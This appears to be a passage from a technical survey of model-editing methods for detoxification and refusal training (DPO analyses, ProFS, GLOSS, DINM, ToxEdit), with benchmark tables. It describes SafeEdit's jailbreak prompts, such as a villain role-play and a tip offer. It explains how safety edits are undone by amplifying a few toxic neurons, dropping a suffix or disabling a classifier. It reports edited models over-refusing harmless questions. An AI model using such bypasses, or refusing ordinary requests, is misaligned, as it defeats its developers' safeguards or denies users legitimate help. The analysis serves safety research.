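Here kᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is its output vector (a column of W), which these papers call a value vector. Adding kᵢwᵢ to the hidden state multiplies the probability of each token t by exp(kᵢ uₜ·wᵢ), where uₜ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The model then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If uₜ·wᵢ is 0.5, an activation of 2 multiplies the token's probability by about 2.7 before rescaling, and an activation of −2 divides it by the same amount.

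Geva and colleagues took 120 GPT-2 neurons and asked graduate students to look for themes in the 30 tokens each neuron promotes most. The students could assign 37% of the tokens to a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. One neuron, for example, promoted "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The researchers also found that a token usually becomes the model's top prediction because a few neurons promote it strongly. Tokens seem to lose the top place mostly because other tokens rise above them, with little sign that neurons push them down directly.

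This suggested making harmless words more likely instead of suppressing toxic ones. The researchers took less than five minutes to pick ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed each one's activation at 3, a fairly high value. They compared this method with banning a list of words and with self-debiasing, which reduces the probability of words that become more likely when the prompt encourages toxic text.

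| Treatment of GPT-2 | Toxic continuations | Threats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 16.4% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons chosen by hand | 30.8% | 6.0% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons chosen with Perspective API | 52.7% | 13.3% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 7.8% | 23.9 |
| Banned words | 46.9% | 16.3% | – |

Banning words had almost no effect on threats, presumably because people can make threats without swearing. Choosing the ten neurons by hand nearly halved toxicity but raised perplexity by 17%. Choosing them automatically did little to reduce toxicity, so the result depends heavily on which neurons are used.

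Geva and colleagues note that their method changes only how strongly the model's information shows in the output, not the information itself. They applied the method as steering, but a developer could write its effect into the layer's bias, as with APNEAP's shift.

### What preference training does to toxic neurons

A common form of safety fine-tuning is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training lowers this loss:

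loss = −log σ(β log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − β log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)])

The preferred continuation is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The model being trained assigns them probabilities p, and the original model assigns them probabilities p₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a small constant. The loss falls as the preferred continuation becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than under the original model.

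Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changes inside GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters and 98,304 MLP neurons. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the last layer's hidden states, on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it reached 94% accuracy. The probe is a vector, so they could pick out the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest to it in direction. Many of these neurons promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of their vectors from the last hidden state cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

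They then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one they had pushed towards toxicity with the probe. After about 6,000 pairs, the score had fallen to 0.208, while perplexity had risen from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet the weights had barely changed. Every set of parameters, including the toxic output vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

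The toxic neurons had become less active. A neuron responds when the hidden state points in roughly the same direction as the neuron's input weights. Lee and colleagues found that many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the hidden state away from the toxic neurons' input weights. The model could still produce toxic text but had learned to bypass the neurons that promote it.

Multiplying the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten after DPO made the neurons respond strongly again. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and perplexity did not get worse. Anyone with white-box access could make this change, which affects only seven of the model's 98,304 neurons.

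### Toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO works by reducing the activations of a few toxic neurons. If it does, an editor could get the same result by deleting those neurons. In the original versions of GPT-2 medium and three larger models, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If these neurons were responsible for DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it does with DPO.

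| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons moved the hidden state away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it closer.

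Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, by whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was initially positive or negative. Neurons that point towards toxicity help when their activation falls, and those that point away help when it rises. Changing all four groups together matched or beat DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close in the other two models. This result is less surprising because the researchers had chosen only the neurons that moved away from toxicity.

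These results support Lee and colleagues' finding that toxic neurons survive DPO, but not their explanation that the neurons' lower activity causes most of the improvement. The experiment with the seven neurons is consistent with these results, because amplifying a few toxic neurons tenfold can make GPT-2 toxic again even if they contribute little to toxicity at their normal strength.

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested deletion by setting the activations of the 500 most toxic neurons to zero. The toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They also found "non-toxic" neurons that promote swear words when their activation is negative. Deleting only the neurons that look toxic therefore leaves many others that can promote the same words.

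An alternative is to adjust many neurons slightly. In one method, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of each group's neurons by 1%, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This equalled or beat DPO on all four models, though Llama's F1 fell from 0.225 to 0.196. They got roughly similar results without a probe, by defining the toxic direction as the difference between the average embeddings of five offensive words and five friendly ones, including "hello" and "thanks". They made these changes while the model was running, but if each neuron keeps the same multiplier for every input, a developer could store the change in the weights by rescaling the columns of W.

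### ProFS removes directions instead of neurons

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces). ProFS looks for a few toxic directions and removes them from every neuron's output vector in the layers it edits, so it doesn't have to choose neurons. It uses the same kind of sentence pairs as DPO but involves no training. It takes four steps for each layer.

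1. Run the model on each pair and represent each sentence by one vector from that layer. Subtract the harmless sentence's vector from the toxic one's. This cancels much of what the two have in common, such as their topic.
2. Average the vectors of the harmless sentences to get the mean direction μ. In GPT-2, this direction mainly promotes punctuation and words such as "the" and "and". Remove the part of each difference that lies along μ.
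3. Stack the remaining differences as the rows of a matrix T, and apply singular value decomposition (SVD). This finds the direction that accounts for as much of the differences as possible, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Keep the first k directions, v₁ to vₖ.
4. Replace the layer's second MLP matrix W with (I − P)W, where I is the identity matrix and P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ.

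Suppose there are two dimensions and one toxic direction. The harmless sentences average μ = (4, 0), and two pairs of sentences give the differences (6, 3) and (−5, 2). Removing the part along μ leaves (0, 3) and (0, 2), so the toxic direction is (0, 1). P then has a 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying W by I − P sets the second number of every output vector to zero.

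| Neuron's output vector | After the edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | Unchanged |
| (0, 2) | (0, 0) | Contributes nothing |
| (2, −1) | (2, 0) | Keeps only its harmless part |

The last neuron points away from toxicity, so a search for toxic neurons would miss it. But when its activation is −1, it adds (−2, 1) to the hidden state, which pushes towards toxicity. After the edit, the neuron can no longer push the hidden state towards or away from toxicity.

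The example also shows why the second step is necessary. Without it, SVD on (6, 3) and (−5, 2) gives a main direction of about (0.99, 0.16), almost the same as μ, so the edit would remove common words and leave most of the toxicity. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped this step on GPT-2 medium, toxicity fell from 48% to 9.9%, the lowest figure in their paper. But perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9, and the model continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin (Phacronictes alb".

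AlphaEdit also uses a projection, but it projects the inputs to W so that protected keys keep their old outputs. ProFS projects the outputs, so the edited MLP matrix cannot write along the removed directions for any input, although the attention heads and the unedited layers still can.

The effect depends heavily on which layers are edited. In GPT-2, which has 24 layers, editing layers 15–24 lowered toxicity to 26.8%, while editing layers 1–10 raised it to 74.6%. Editing all 24 left it at 49.8%, with a perplexity of 46. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to the lower layers processing basic features of text, while concepts such as toxicity appear in higher layers.

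### How ProFS compares with DPO

Uppaal and colleagues ran ProFS and DPO on GPT-2 medium with different numbers of pairs. They also swapped the labels on some pairs, so the toxic sentence counted as the harmless one.

| Data | DPO: toxicity | Perplexity | ProFS: toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.0% | 29.7 | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 5 pairs | 47.9% | 29.7 | 40.7% | 31.2 |
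| 50 pairs | 47.4% | 29.8 | 30.6% | 31.4 |
| 500 pairs | 37.6% | 29.8 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| 1,000 pairs | 37.6% | 29.8 | 26.6% | 32.3 |
| 500 pairs, half with swapped labels | 51.4% | 30.0 | 28.2% | 32.0 |

ProFS needs far less data than DPO. It reduced toxicity more with 50 pairs than DPO did with 1,000. With 500 pairs, it took 16 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 187 seconds for DPO. But it raised perplexity by 9%, while DPO barely changed it.

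The comparison probably understates what DPO can do with more data. Lee and colleagues used DPO to cut GPT-2's toxicity score by 54% after about 6,000 pairs, and Yang and colleagues cut it by 61% with 24,576 pairs. ProFS cut it by 44%, and going from 500 pairs to 1,000 hardly helped. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the unedited model's score differed across the three studies (0.453, 0.545 and 0.480). Still, ProFS seems most useful when labelled pairs are scarce.

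Uppaal and colleagues report that, on four larger models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, ProFS with 500 pairs almost always reduced toxicity more than DPO with 2,000. ProFS changed the models' average scores on seven general tests by less than one percentage point. Mistral had the largest drop, from 64.2% to 63.6%, whereas DPO raised its score to 65.3%.

Methods that intervene while the model runs can reduce toxicity further. DExperts, which adjusts each word choice by comparing a non-toxic "expert" model with a toxic "anti-expert", brought GPT-2's toxicity down to 13.9% in the same paper. But it raised the perplexity of the generated text from 18.5 to 26.4, while ProFS raised it to 19.0. DExperts also needs the extra models whenever the main model runs.

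ProFS resists wrong labels because swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of its difference, turning (0, 3) into (0, −3), for example. Both lie on the same line, so SVD finds the same direction. The directions depend on TᵀT, the sum of each row multiplied by itself, which removes the sign. The swap also changes the estimate of μ, but only a little, because the average toxic and non-toxic vectors in GPT-2 point in almost the same direction. In DPO, by contrast, a swapped pair trains the model to prefer the toxic sentence. With half the labels swapped, DPO made GPT-2 slightly more toxic than it had been before training.

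This protection covers swapped labels but not every kind of bad data. If the two sentences in a pair differ in topic and neither is abusive, the difference between them points in a direction unrelated to toxicity, and flipping its sign won't correct it. ProFS still worked on this dataset even though some of the sentences labeled toxic are not, so it can tolerate at least some pairs like that.

Uppaal and colleagues also describe ProFS as a "denoised" version of a single DPO step. In a simplified one-layer model, they show that the first DPO update mixes the toxic directions with the mean direction and random noise, while ProFS is designed to isolate the toxic part. In GPT-2, the first DPO updates overlapped with the toxic directions much more than random matrices did. But DPO takes many steps, so the two methods may still produce different models.

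ProFS lowers a model's tendency to produce abuse without erasing its knowledge of offensive language. In one of the paper's examples, an edited Mistral model could still explain the origin of a common swear word and why slurs hurt people. A model should be able to explain these things, but this also means that the offensive words remain in the model after the edit.

### Is toxicity really a few directions?

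ProFS assumes that toxicity lies in a small subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions. For GPT-2, Uppaal and colleagues removed two directions per layer, both of which promoted swear words and insults. The third and fourth promoted words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization", so removing more directions would have started to erase ordinary topics. They removed ten for the larger models and warn that a poor choice of directions can drastically damage a model's abilities.

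Yang and colleagues applied SVD to the 128 most toxic output vectors in GPT-2 medium. The top three directions corresponded to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. But 74.7% of all the model's output vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons reduced toxicity along one direction and increased it along another. They concluded that they could not sort neurons into coherent groups by these directions, and went back to using a single toxic direction.

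Those percentages are almost exactly what chance would produce. If a vector's sign along each of three directions were decided by a coin toss, the signs would be mixed in six of the eight possible outcomes, or 75% of the time. The finding therefore suggests that most neurons have no consistent relation to toxicity, so there is good reason not to label each one "toxic" or "anti-toxic", but it is not strong evidence against a toxic subspace. ProFS also doesn't depend on a neuron's signs agreeing, because it removes the vector's component along every chosen direction, whether positive or negative.

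A more serious problem for ProFS is that it looks for toxic directions separately in each layer. When Duan and colleagues repeated its search on Qwen3-0.6B with 500 pairs, the main direction promoted swear words in layers 21 and 22, but "Conference" and "Broadcasting" in layer 27. Projecting that direction out of layer 27 would probably remove something other than toxicity. Duan and colleagues argue that some layers express toxicity only weakly, so noise from a small sample can hide it.

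Duan and colleagues' method, GLOSS, collects candidate directions from every layer and ranks them by how many of their top tokens appear on a list of bad words. It then combines the highest-ranked candidates into one subspace for the whole model and projects the MLP weights away from it. They report lower toxicity than with ProFS on six models.

Their evidence that all layers share the same toxic directions is mixed. Directions from some neighbouring layers were almost identical, but others differed considerably. In another test, they took the average hidden state for ordinary Wikipedia sentences in the first and last layers and added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer. The top tokens became swear words, which they call strong evidence for a shared subspace. But they read the tokens from both layers with the same unembedding matrix, so adding a large enough multiple of a swear-word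 direction would produce swear words at any layer, whether or not the layer itself uses that direction.

*GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), an earlier paper on the same method, found that projecting all the layers at once can significantly impair the model, even when the layers share the same directions, and that editing the early layers does particular damage. This agrees with the ProFS results on GPT-2.

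All of these edits leave the attention weights unchanged. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) describes a method that edits both attention and MLP layers. For each selected weight matrix, the method averages the inputs the matrix receives from toxic prompts and, separately, from non-toxic ones. It then subtracts a rank-one matrix built from the toxic average and the difference between the two averages. The toxic average acts as the key, so the edit should have the most effect on inputs that resemble it. But if the two averages are nearly parallel, as Uppaal and colleagues found for sentence vectors in GPT-2, non-toxic inputs will also match the key, and the edit will change the model's response to them too.

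The directions researchers have found so far mostly concern vocabulary. GLOSS selects its directions with a list of bad words, and ProFS learned from pairs in which the toxic sentence often contains obscenities. Duan and colleagues say that a classifier or a measure of implicit bias could replace the list. Without such a change, these edits may work better against swearing than against a politely worded insult to somebody's religion, which may contain no word on the list.

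## Can an edit made from one example teach a model to refuse harmful requests?

Some researchers use "detoxification" to mean getting a model to refuse harmful requests, including those in jailbreak prompts, rather than making its language less abusive. Wang and colleagues, who introduced DINM, claim that one edit made from one example can protect a model against questions and attacks not in that example.

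### The SafeEdit benchmark

To test such edits, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit. GPT-4 wrote 540 harmful questions, 60 for each of nine categories: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. The researchers also collected 48 attack prompts, each with a blank for a question. In 38 of them, the user sets up a pretence such as a role-play or a research experiment.

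In one test case, the harmful question is where to sell stolen art. The attack prompt has the model play a villain named Dr. AI, who is describing his plan to a captured hero. The prompt ends with the opening words of his first step. Each case comes with a safe answer and an unsafe one. GPT-4 wrote the safe answer, which includes an apology and an explanation of the refusal. An older OpenAI model, on which the attacks usually worked, wrote the unsafe answer.

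An editing method changes the model using this one case, and the researchers then run five tests.

| Test | Question | Attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success | Same | Same | Selling stolen art, with the villain |
| Generalisation: question only | Same | None | Selling stolen art, asked plainly |
| Generalisation: other attack | Same | New | Selling stolen art, with the offer of a ten-dollar tip |
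| Generalisation: other question | New | Same | Manipulating stocks, with the villain |
| Generalisation: both new | New | New | Intimidating someone with foul language, with the tip |

Only the last test shares nothing with the edit. Its attacks come from three prompts that Wang and colleagues set aside, so a good score is weak evidence that the edited model resists jailbreaks in general.

Wang and colleagues used a text classifier to label each answer as safe or unsafe. They trained it on human-labelled answers, and it reached about 97% accuracy on their test set. But it measures only safety, so a meaningless answer can pass. To look for side effects, they also tested the edited models on trivia questions and news summaries, and measured fluency. Fluency here means the variety of word sequences in an answer, which falls when the text is repetitive.

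### How DINM edits a model

DINM takes four steps.

1. It runs the model on the safe answer and on the unsafe one, and compares the hidden states after each layer. It picks the layer where the distance between them is greatest.
2. It freezes every weight in the model except that layer's second MLP matrix, W.
3. It adds a fixed suffix to the end of every user's prompt, beginning "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer."
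4. It trains W for ten steps on the attack and the safe answer, to lower this loss:

loss = 0.1 × (−log p(safe answer | attack)) + KL(p_edited ‖ p_original)

The first term falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. The second, the KL divergence, measures how much the edit has changed the model's response to one harmless request. In the stolen art case, the harmless request is about the pros and cons of listening to loud music.

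Suppose for simplicity that each answer is a single choice. The unedited model gives the safe answer a probability of 1%, and it gives two possible replies to the harmless request probabilities of 80% and 20%. The loss is 0.1 × 4.61 + 0, or 0.46. If training raises the safe answer to 50% but also makes the two harmless replies equally likely, the loss becomes 0.1 × 0.69 + 0.22, or 0.29. The loss has improved even though the response to the harmless request has changed a lot.

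Another weakness is that the rule for choosing the layer may favour late layers whatever the answers are about. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the state's norm tends to grow with depth, and so does the distance between any two answers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the rule chose layer 29 for 1,147 of the 1,350 test cases and layer 30 or 32 for the rest. In Mistral-7B-v0.1 it chose the last layer every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method of locating toxicity is relatively simple.

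### DINM against other editing methods

Wang and colleagues compared DINM with FT-L, MEND and Ext-Sub. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced Ext-Sub, which uses two LoRA modules, small sets of extra weights that add a change to a model's matrices. The "expert" module is trained on ordinary instructions and the "anti-expert" on toxic ones. Subtracting the whole anti-expert would harm the model, because even toxic text requires grammar and coherence, so Ext-Sub tries to subtract only the toxic part.

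Ext-Sub does this row by row. The direction midway between the expert's row and the anti-expert's row represents what the two have in common, so Ext-Sub subtracts from the expert's row only the part of the anti-expert's row at right angles to that direction. Suppose the expert's row is (4, 3) and the anti-expert's is (3, 4). The midway direction is (1, 1). The part of the anti-expert's row along that direction is (3.5, 3.5), and the part at right angles is (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the second part from the expert's row gives (4.5, 2.5), which is still close to the original. Subtracting the anti-expert's whole row would give (1, −1).

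In Hu and colleagues' own test of 200 instructions on LLaMA-7B, Ext-Sub reduced the share of toxic answers from 12.5% to 6.0% (from 25 answers to 12), compared with 10.0% for plain subtraction. They measured abusive language, so the result doesn't show whether Ext-Sub can teach refusals.

These are the SafeEdit results, as percentages of safe answers. "Generalisation" is the average of the four generalisation tests.

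| Method | Llama 2: defence success | Generalisation | Both new | Mistral: defence success | Generalisation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.44 | 43.51 | 21.15 | 41.33 | 47.30 | 48.70 |
| FT-L | 97.70 | 68.12 | 38.81 | 69.85 | 54.27 | 51.81 |
| MEND | 92.88 | 62.47 | 30.93 | 88.74 | 66.12 | 56.44 |
| Ext-Sub | – | 58.92 | 46.81 | – | 53.12 | 41.81 |
| DINM | 96.02 | 86.74 | 77.54 | 95.41 | 96.84 | 93.59 |

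The table corrects two averages for FT-L. Wang and colleagues list higher figures, 74.04% and 57.38%, because they included defence success, which they left out of the averages for the other methods. Ext-Sub has no score for defence success because it trains on the whole training set instead of a single case.

After editing with FT-L, Llama 2 resisted the attack in the example almost every time but still gave unsafe answers to most new questions combined with new attacks. DINM did far better on that test, but its lead depends partly on technical settings. Training adds filler tokens to make texts the same length, and when Wang and colleagues put them on the left instead of the right, DINM's generalisation on Llama 2 fell from 86.74% to 78.34%.

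### How much of the improvement comes from the edit?

DINM combines an edit with a suffix, and the suffix could help even without the edit. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing one part of the method at a time. The figures here are averages over all five tests, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Version | Llama 2: all five tests | Both new | Mistral: all five tests | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
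| Unedited model | 43.70 | 21.15 | 46.10 | 48.70 |
| Suffix without the edit | 64.75 | 55.33 | 71.64 | 74.81 |
| Edit without the suffix | 81.74 | 52.17 | 80.33 | 60.60 |
| Random layer | 80.26 | 60.07 | 67.88 | 62.07 |
| No penalty for changing harmless answers | 89.96 | 76.67 | 97.40 | 93.37 |
| Full DINM | 88.59 | 77.54 | 96.55 | 93.59 |

The suffix alone accounts for about half of DINM's improvement on each model. When the question and the attack are both new, the suffix alone does better than the edit alone. This weakens the case for DINM as a safeguard in open-weight models, because the suffix isn't stored in the weights and anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. A company that controls the prompt could add the suffix without editing the model.

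The edit does contribute something. Without the suffix, DINM averages about 78% on the four generalisation tests for Llama 2 and 76% for Mistral, roughly ten points better than the best rival on each model. On Mistral, the edit and the suffix also work much better together than separately.

A suffix with an explicit instruction to refuse unsafe requests raised Mistral's five-test average further, to 98.74%. But it damaged general performance more, so Wang and colleagues kept the milder wording.

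They concluded from the random-layer result that finding the right layer matters a lot. On Mistral, the "random" layer was the first one, and editing it scored lower than adding the suffix without changing any weights. Editing layers 15 and 31 did somewhat better, at 76.73% and 77.57%, but still far worse than editing layer 32.

The last layer is clearly the best of the four tested. That doesn't establish that harmful behaviour resides there, since the last layer also most directly influences word choice. Ten training steps may be enough to make an apology likely after almost any prompt. Editing layer 31 left Mistral's trivia score at 51.64%, about the same as before the edit, so the weaker defence at least avoided that damage.

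The penalty for changing harmless answers made little difference. Removing it raised Llama 2's trivia score by 1.4 percentage points and lowered Mistral's by 1.5. One harmless request is probably too small a sample to preserve the model's other abilities.

### DINM against fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also compared DINM with two forms of safety training on the 4,050 examples in the SafeEdit training set. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to produce the safe answers, and DPO then trains it to prefer them to the unsafe ones. They also tested Self-Reminder, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts each request inside a prompt that reminds the model to answer safely.

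The table shows the average percentage of safe answers on two tests, "question only" and "both new", and the score on trivia questions. The researchers used a separate set of prompts for this comparison, and the DINM row averages the results of three edits, each made from a different example.

| Method | Llama 2: safe answers | Trivia | Mistral: safe answers | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.93 | 55.15 | 47.96 | 51.24 |
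| SFT | 81.30 | 54.63 | 87.53 | 10.25 |
| DPO | 84.20 | 50.14 | 93.70 | 6.12 |
| Self-Reminder | 77.90 | 48.14 | 52.47 | 41.55 |
| DINM | 88.23 | 51.62 | 97.12 | 42.88 |

For Llama 2, DINM scores 92.20% in the paper's main text, but the three edits listed in the appendix average 88.23%, ranging from 84.32% to 92.84%. The weakest was no better than DPO. The result depends heavily on the example chosen, and Wang and colleagues suggest looking for better examples or adding further training signals.

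DINM did less damage to Mistral than either form of fine-tuning, but a fall in trivia scores from 51% to 6% suggests that the fine-tuning went wrong. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and the researchers trained it only on refusals, so it may have learned to refuse most questions. Developers usually mix ordinary requests into safety training to prevent this. DINM therefore beat a crude form of fine-tuning, using one example instead of thousands, but it remains unclear how it would compare with a careful one.

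### Refusals of harmless questions

DINM has a milder version of the same problem. Wang and colleagues report that edited models usually apologised and declined to answer when asked which city is home to the International Criminal Court. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the model gives answers like the one in the edit even to harmless questions.

In their main results, Mistral's trivia score fell from 51.24% to 47.53%, and its summarisation score from 16.43 to 13.01. They describe DINM's effect on general abilities as relatively minor. But these results come from a single edit, and the appendix shows that it damaged trivia scores the least of the three they tried. Across the three edits, the average trivia score was 42.88% and the lowest was 36.56%.

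Over-refusal may also explain some of DINM's success. Wang and colleagues found that an edit based on one category of harm protected the model against the others. For example, an edit about offensive language also made the model refuse requests related to physical harm. After an edit in any one category, over 70% of Llama 2's answers in the other categories were safe, as were over 95% of Mistral's. The researchers suggest that different kinds of harmful request activate the same part of the model.

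A simpler explanation is that the edit makes the model likely to refuse almost any prompt. This would produce high scores in every category and also explain the answer about the court. SafeEdit's five safety tests can't distinguish the two explanations, because they contain no harmless requests.

The edited models also repeat themselves. After the edit, Mistral answered the stolen art question by repeating one sentence about breaking the law. Its fluency score fell from 5.34 to 4.58, and Llama 2's fell from 6.66 to 5.28. Wang and colleagues list repetition among DINM's limitations. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found severe repetition in most of the six models they edited with DINM.

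### Does DINM erase anything?

Wang and colleagues argue that DINM partly erases the "toxic region" of a model, whereas SFT and DPO only bypass it. Using a probe like the one Lee and colleagues used to study DPO, they measured how closely the vectors in W pointed in the probe's toxic direction and how much the activity entering W changed. In Mistral, DINM lowered the toxicity of W by 2.72% and did not change the incoming activity. SFT and DPO left the toxicity of W almost unchanged but shifted the activity.

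The unchanged activity is not evidence of a different mechanism. DINM freezes everything before W, so the same prompt must produce the same input to W before and after the edit. SFT trains all the model's weights and can spread its changes across the whole network, so it is less surprising that any one matrix barely moved.

A fall of 2.72% is also very small for a claim of erasure. The probe measures the wrong kind of toxicity, because Wang and colleagues trained it on abusive online comments. Polite instructions for selling stolen art might contain nothing the probe would recognise.

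DINM uses the unsafe answer to choose a layer, then trains the model only to give the safe answer, without specifically targeting the harmful one. Patil and colleagues found that the true answer was often still readable in the hidden states of a model edited to say "I don't know", and something similar could happen here. Wang and colleagues did not test for this. They call their account of the mechanism hypothetical and say that DINM reduces toxicity only "to a certain extent". Their results show that the model responds differently, but give little evidence that it has lost the ability to produce the harmful answer.

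### ToxEdit edits a copy and uses it selectively

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, call the refusal of harmless requests "over-editing" and give the example of an edited model that won't explain how to aim a slingshot better. Their method, ToxEdit, keeps the original weights and switches to edited ones only when a prompt appears harmful.

1. ToxEdit puts a safety instruction in front of each prompt. It runs the model on 4,000 harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones, and records the hidden state at the last token of each.
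2. For each layer, it trains a support vector machine, a simple classifier that looks for a flat boundary between the two groups of hidden states. It keeps the layer where the classifier works best. In all three models that Lu and colleagues tested, this was somewhere between layers 10 and 15, where the classifier was almost perfect.
3. It copies that layer's second MLP matrix and trains the copy for ten steps on one harmful prompt and its safe answer. There is no penalty for changing harmless answers, since harmless prompts should never reach the copy.
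4. When the model is in use, the classifier reads the hidden state of each new prompt. If the prompt looks harmful, the model uses the edited copy. Otherwise, it uses the original matrix.

Models detect harmful content in much earlier layers than DINM edits. Lu and colleagues suggest that the middle layers link this content to refusal, and that jailbreaks may disrupt the link in later layers.

They also added a measure called defence locality to SafeEdit to detect over-editing. It scores how close in meaning the edited model's answers to harmless requests are to the original model's, with 100 for a perfect match. They measured fluency on harmless requests, whereas Wang and colleagues had used harmful ones. In the table below, generalisation is again the average of the four tests.

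| Model | Method | Generalisation | Defence locality | Fluency | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | None | 32.97 | – | 7.89 | 64.83 |
| | DINM | 99.40 | 3.92 | 1.20 | 62.98 |
| | ToxEdit | 98.55 | 95.36 | 8.07 | 62.69 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | None | 43.51 | – | 7.66 | 55.15 |
| | DINM | 86.74 | 13.55 | 3.43 | 53.37 |
| | ToxEdit | 98.46 | 98.02 | 7.56 | 53.73 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | None | 20.63 | – | 7.41 | 59.18 |
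| | DINM | 73.95 | 66.16 | 6.69 | 59.57 |
| | ToxEdit | 97.76 | 94.62 | 7.22 | 59.35 |

DINM's low locality scores show damage that the trivia scores did not. On Llama 2, DINM lowered the trivia score by less than two points, but the model's answers to harmless requests had little in common with its answers before the edit. In one example, it refused to describe the differences between Python and JavaScript. Llama 3 with DINM answered a question about food for a sick girlfriend with repeated apologies. It is hard to see how a model in that state could still answer 63% of trivia questions, unless the two tests used different prompting.

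Some of DINM's collapse on Llama 3 may be due to poor settings. Lu and colleagues say they used the settings from the original papers, but Wang and colleagues had not tested Llama 3. Wang and colleagues had also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) 50 times as high for Llama 2 as for Mistral, so settings that suit one model may ruin another. DINM's near-perfect generalisation on Mistral-7B-v0.1 didn't carry over to the newer, instruction-trained Mistral either.

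A high locality score can be misleading on its own, because an edit that does nothing will also score well. FT-L scored 95.40 for locality on Mistral, but its generalisation was 19.75%, no better than the unedited model's. Of the methods compared, only ToxEdit scored above 90 on both measures, and it did so on all three models.

### The detector does most of the work

When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and sent every prompt through the edited matrix, Llama 3's defence locality fell from 95.36 to 6.71, while generalisation rose slightly, to 99.29%. So the edited matrix is no more selective than DINM's. It makes the model refuse almost everything, and the classifier controls when the model uses it. A developer could get much the same result by attaching the classifier to the model and returning a stock refusal whenever it detects a harmful prompt.

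ToxEdit therefore depends on how well its detector works, which in turn depends on the detector's training data. When the researchers left jailbreaks out of the harmful training examples, the share of safe answers to new questions with new attacks fell from 98.74% to 74.40%. With jailbreaks included, the detector did well on SafeEdit's new attacks, but most of SafeEdit's attacks rely on some kind of pretence, so a very different attack might get past the detector.

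The protection also depends partly on the safety instruction. Without it, generalisation fell to 88.39% and locality to 74.79. Like DINM's suffix, the instruction is text that whoever runs the model can remove.

Lu and colleagues also trained the detector on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from a different collection. The model still refused nearly all of SafeEdit's attacks, but locality fell to about 65, roughly the same as FT-L's score on that model. They conclude that ToxEdit doesn't depend strongly on a particular dataset. That seems right for refusing attacks, but the detector raised many more false alarms when trained on the other collection.

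The harmless requests in the paper's sample results are also easy to recognise, such as a request for an ASCII drawing of a house or for food that is good for an illness. A harder test would use questions like the one about the slingshot, or the harmless prompts in XSTest that sound alarming, and ToxEdit may well refuse more of those.

*EVA* (2026), which proposes another editing method, criticises DINM and similar methods for needing too much data to find what to edit. That criticism fits ToxEdit, which uses 6,000 prompts, better than DINM, which needs only one example.

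As with WISE, GRACE and LOKA, anyone who has the files can bypass the edit, in this case by turning off the classifier.

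## Can edits defend a model against jailbreak attacks?

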